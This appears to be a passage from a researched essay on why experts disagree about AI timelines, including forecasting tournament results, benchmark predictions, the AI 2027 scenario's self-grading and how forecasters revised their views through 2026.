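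Some of the disagreement may also come down to whether a person is an optimist or a pessimist, a suggestion attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. The studies above didn't measure personality, but the tournament offers a rough check. If the specialists were simply more pessimistic by nature, they should have been more pessimistic about everything. They did give higher chances than the superforecasters to extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and disease, but the difference was much larger for AI. So temperament may be part of the explanation, but something specific to AI must be the rest. Temperament also explains people's hopes and fears better than their predicted dates, since an optimist and a pessimist can both expect superintelligence in 2040.

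### Who gains from bold claims, and who gains from doubt?

AI companies have an incentive to make bold predictions. A company that expects to build the most important invention in history can raise more money and recruit better researchers than one that expects to sell useful office software. Warnings that AI might end the world can serve the same purpose, because they make the company's product sound powerful.

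But companies can also profit from doubt. In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compared the debate with earlier ones about tobacco, industrial chemicals and global warming, in which industries encouraged doubt about science that threatened their profits. He thought AI companies might do the same to avoid regulation, and that they would probably succeed, because the subject is uncertain and there are already plenty of sincere skeptics to quote. Most of the skepticism he saw in 2018 looked to him like honest debate.

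The same company can have both interests, and might tell investors that superintelligence is close while telling legislators that it is too speculative to regulate. Critics and researchers have interests too. Safety organisations, including Baum's, find it easier to raise money when people are worried. An academic who has spent twenty years on a rival method has reasons to hope that language models fail. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study of skeptical and concerned forecasters, has long funded work on AI risk, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

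Experts' financial interests don't determine whether their forecasts are right. Tobacco companies that denied the harm of smoking were wrong because smoking causes cancer, and they would have been just as wrong if they had made no money from cigarettes. An umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be correct, even though the forecast helps him sell umbrellas.

A person's motive affects how much we learn from their word when we can't check the evidence. Suppose a chief executive would have a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence is near if it were, and a 60% chance if it weren't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that it was near should raise their estimate to 60% after the announcement. If the executive would make the announcement either way, it shouldn't change the estimate at all. Lowering the estimate to 30% because the speaker is biased would be a mistake, since a worthless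 statement isn't evidence for the opposite. A statement against the speaker's interest, such as a safety researcher's admission that the danger now looks smaller, deserves more weight. When the evidence is public, as with a mathematical proof that anyone can run through a proof checker, the motive hardly matters.

### Is the science immature?

*But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the disagreement is a sign of an immature field. Three scientists shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for the research behind modern AI. Two of them, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn about superintelligence, while the third, LeCun, dismisses the danger. The page argues that experts in a mature field don't disagree like this about what a machine will do.

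An immature technology is usually safer, because nobody can build an atomic bomb while physicists are still arguing about what matter is made of. AI is different because developers train their models rather than designing them part by part, so they can make a model more capable without understanding how it works. The page compares this to physicists who could grow ever bigger bombs while still arguing about the principles behind them. It says that the disagreement doesn't prove the book's case, and that readers should judge the arguments directly and treat explanations of the disagreement as an afterthought.

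The argument works well for one part of the dispute. One of the main disagreements between the concerned forecasters and the skeptics was whether a very capable AI would develop dangerous goals. That is a question about how the machine works, so a better science of AI might answer it.

But other parts of the dispute are about how society would respond to AI. The forecasters also disagreed about how governments would react, and the widest gap in METR's pilot was over what faster AI would do to the world. Engineers understood the car engine very well in 1910, but that didn't help them foresee suburbs. Likewise, a complete theory of neural networks wouldn't settle the argument about how fast hospitals change. That depends on how technologies spread, which economists were studying long before language models existed.

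The science is also immature. If nobody understands AI systems well enough to predict what they will become, skeptics can't safely rule out superintelligence in the next few years, and believers can't be confident that it will come.

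## Whose forecasts have held up, and who has changed their mind?

Most people who made checkable forecasts about AI in the past few years underestimated how fast its abilities would grow. But most were right that it would barely affect output and employment by now. The forecasters who expected the most progress have the best recent record on abilities, though several bold predictions by researchers and company leaders have failed, as similar ones have since the 1950s.

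### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, specialists and superforecasters also answered questions that would be resolved within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the chance each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

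| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. The specialists had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. All four results probably came from the same improvement in language models, so they amount to little more than one surprise. They therefore support the view that the specialists understood AI better, but the strength of that evidence is closer to a factor of about four than to the overwhelming factor of about 65 obtained by multiplying the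 ratios for all four questions.

The specialists in climate technology made the opposite mistake. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the specialists had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Perhaps specialists are optimistic about their own field, and people mistake that optimism for insight when the field is doing well.

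Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend.

### Mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Patel reports that they took 88 hours. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the computer-checked proof was 17.4 million lines long and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it to 76,000.

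These researchers' median of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026. Someone who gives an event an even chance of happening within 30 years, and the same chance each year until it happens, gives it between 4% and 5% for the first two years. So the typical researcher was roughly as surprised by these proofs as the tournament's forecasters were by the Olympiad.

Even some people who expected fast progress did not foresee the breakthrough. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

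One reason for the miss is that the models of the time were so weak. Patel recalls that in 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. It would have been strange to predict that such a system was two years from the Riemann hypothesis.

### Test scores

Forecasts of ordinary benchmarks have done better, at least among people who follow AI closely. In a survey by the website AI Digest at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior and unusually bullish. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

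| Question | Value when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
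| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Some of these respondents had an advantage because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, reporting scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. The respondents overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified, which may be partly due to flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI later audited it and found serious flaws in about 82 of its 500 problems. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored about 84%.

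LEAP's panel, which includes many people who follow AI less closely, was much too cautious. When Todd joined it in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, which was also above average, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

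Todd gives two reasons for his errors, and they probably apply to other forecasters too. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged early gains. When a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but the first gain looks small because it is only two points.

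The panel was still too cautious in spring 2026. Asked for the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

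The experts gave an even chance that AI would reach a horizon of eight hours by the start of 2030. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would have to double about every 18 months to get there, but the 50% horizon had been doubling every four to seven months. The experts may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it hasn't happened yet.

### The pace of "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project has graded its own AI 2027 scenario, one of the most specific forecasts anyone has made. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace they had predicted. With more data they raised this to about 75%, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

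The scenario, published in April 2025, has AI go from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. That transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, and from mid-2027 to autumn 2028 at 80%. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to take somewhat longer, because computing power and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly than they have so far.

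These percentages depend on how the forecasters combine very different predictions. In the February review, averaging over categories of prediction gave about 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, the best model scored 74.5% in mid-2025, well short of the predicted 85%.

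Lifland and colleagues reversed their judgment of the most important quantity, how much AI speeds up AI research. In February they thought it was behind schedule. In November they concluded from METR's findings at Anthropic that it was five months ahead. AI research probably did speed up a lot in between, but the reversal also shows how hard it is for outsiders to measure the speedup.

In a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) explain that they thought 2027 the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Progress a little slower than their scenario is therefore roughly what they expected, and if superintelligence doesn't arrive in 2027, that won't by itself discredit them.

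### Predictions that came too early

People have predicted human-level AI too early for almost as long as the field has existed. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of its founders, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no program beat the champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

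I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) points out that Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. When Michie polled computer scientists in 1972 on when machines would reach adult human-level intelligence, about as many answered within twenty years as answered fifty, but the most common answer was more than fifty years, which was right.

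These failures are a reason to distrust confident dates, but they are poor evidence that superintelligence will never arrive, since the chess forecast did come true, 29 years late.

Recent predictions have also failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades "the loudest public predictions about AI". By September it had settled five and counted four as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then, and OpenAI chief Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The only hit was Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet with Paul Christiano that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal by 2025.

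We can't estimate how often bold forecasts fail from five predictions chosen for their loudness, and the site relies partly on AI models to check its verdicts. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. For example, the site marks Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, but Lifland and Kokotajlo judged a similar passage in their own scenario "fairly accurate". That passage describes coding AIs in 2025 that work more like employees than assistants.

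Todd thinks company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. In his experience, what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18. Musk's prediction is already almost a year overdue, which is a bigger miss than Todd describes. Other statements are hard to score. Lockwood, who collects such forecasts, notes that in November 2024 Amodei expected superintelligence "as early as 2026". That year is nearly over, but because he said "as early as", Amodei could still say he only meant it was possible.

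Careful forecasters have erred in this direction too. Ryan Greenblatt had thought it plausible that AI would complete eight-hour programming tasks half the time by August 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), he reported that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without the large jumps he had considered possible.

### Forecasts of effects

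Forecasters did well on the economy as a whole. Todd says he and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he found none in his October review.

People who hold the small-effect view predicted this correctly, but so did Todd, who took AGI by 2030 seriously and still wrote that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". Because both sides made the same prediction, its success doesn't help us decide which of them to believe about 2040.

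Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were much too low. Even so, the $30.4 billion that the three companies were earning at the end of 2025 was only about 0.1% of American GDP, and it could double several more times before it showed clearly in the national accounts. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. AI use at work also grew a little faster than expected. Most panelists thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

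In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, according to figures that the AI Forecast Ledger cites, and there is now a shortage. Hinton's forecast was about ability, but his advice assumed that AI with that ability would quickly replace radiologists. People who expect AI's effects to be slow would have correctly warned him against that assumption.

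### Who has changed their mind?

LEAP gives the best evidence on how opinion has changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, its panelists used the Technological Richter Scale, on which electricity is at Level 8, to predict how much AI would matter by 2040.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

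The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI the most in the 2022 tournament, changed their forecasts the most, and the gap between them and the experts halved. The level they most often thought likeliest rose from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, while 15% came to expect more from AI and 11% came to expect less.

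The panel answered before this year's major proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. People who publish their own forecasts have since revised them much further.

Daniel Kokotajlo has moved his forecasts both later and earlier. In January 2026, newspapers reported that he had pushed back his date for AI that can program without human help. One such article was the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* that such articles contained substantial errors. At the time, his median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its programmers than give it up, was late 2029. By April it was mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027.

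Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. METR had improved its measurements, new models had stayed on the faster trend, and Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also decided that an automated coder would need to handle tasks that take a person one year instead of three. This may be a good judgment, but he based it on being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, not on a measurement. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date about six months closer.

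Ajeya Cotra changed her mind within weeks. On 14 January she predicted that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous model. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours. But if it is right, a time horizon that doubles every seven months would pass her forecast before the end of the year.

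METR's report in November prompted the largest round of revisions, including those by the AI Futures forecasters and Patel. Even Christiano, who had bet against the Olympiad gold medal, now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* that he was shortening his timelines again, and that listening to Christiano had pushed him further in that direction.

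So many people changing their minds at once is weaker evidence than it looks, because they didn't do so independently. Most of them read the same report about one company, and some also persuaded each other. If METR overestimated the speed-up, many of them will be wrong for the same reason.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the revisions go in the right direction but should have come sooner, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast their internal work was going, and people who believed them would have had less to revise. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

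Others haven't changed their minds much. Ege Erdil still puts full automation around 2040, and Narayanan still thinks AI resembles earlier technologies. In September, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson wrote in *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (2026) that AI would not take off in the next six months. She thinks one could say that superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years people have had writing, and that elections, inequality and the environment are more pressing. She made her forecast before METR's report came out. It is one of the few skeptical predictions with a near deadline, March 2027, though she doesn't define what would count as a launch.

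### Do good short-term forecasts make long-term ones believable?

The case for trusting the people who expected fast progress is that they said the trends would continue when many others expected a slowdown, and they could have been wrong. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* extends this argument to high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). It reasons that respondents to the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030, so "naively" AI is on track for HLMI in 2030.

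But people in the same survey who expected HLMI later predicted the benchmarks slightly better, though the difference was too small to be meaningful. Epoch AI explains that this can happen because someone may expect HLMI to take decades either because they expect scores to rise slowly or because they think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real work. Lifland and Erdil disagree mainly about what the scores mean, so Erdil could predict every score correctly and still expect full automation around 2040.

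In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how worried they were about humanity's long-term future. That may change when more questions are settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will say that AGI exists. Specialists gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

An invented example shows how far a good record of forecasting benchmarks can raise the estimated chance of superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence by 2050 requires three steps: test scores must keep rising, the skills must carry over to messy real work, and automated research must then take AI well beyond the human level. Someone who gives the first step a 50% chance, and each later step a 60% chance if the earlier ones happen, puts the chance of all three at 18%. If several years of correct forecasts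 raise the first step to 90%, the total rises to 32%, which is too large a change to ignore. Even if scores were certain to keep rising, the total would be only 36%, because this evidence doesn't change the chances of the other two steps.

People disagree about whether the mathematical results bear on those steps. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that AI is starting to automate proof, but that there is very little evidence it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel accepts much of this but replies that AI research doesn't need such abilities. He argues that mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method improves its models, which it can find out by trying it. If he is right, progress in mathematics is a reasonable guide to progress in AI research. It is a weaker guide to progress in medicine or diplomacy,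 where checking an answer can take years.

METR's findings matter more here than any benchmark because they are about AI research itself. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, says the findings made him think it much more likely that AI research will be automated soon, but only moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. METR couldn't test whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips.
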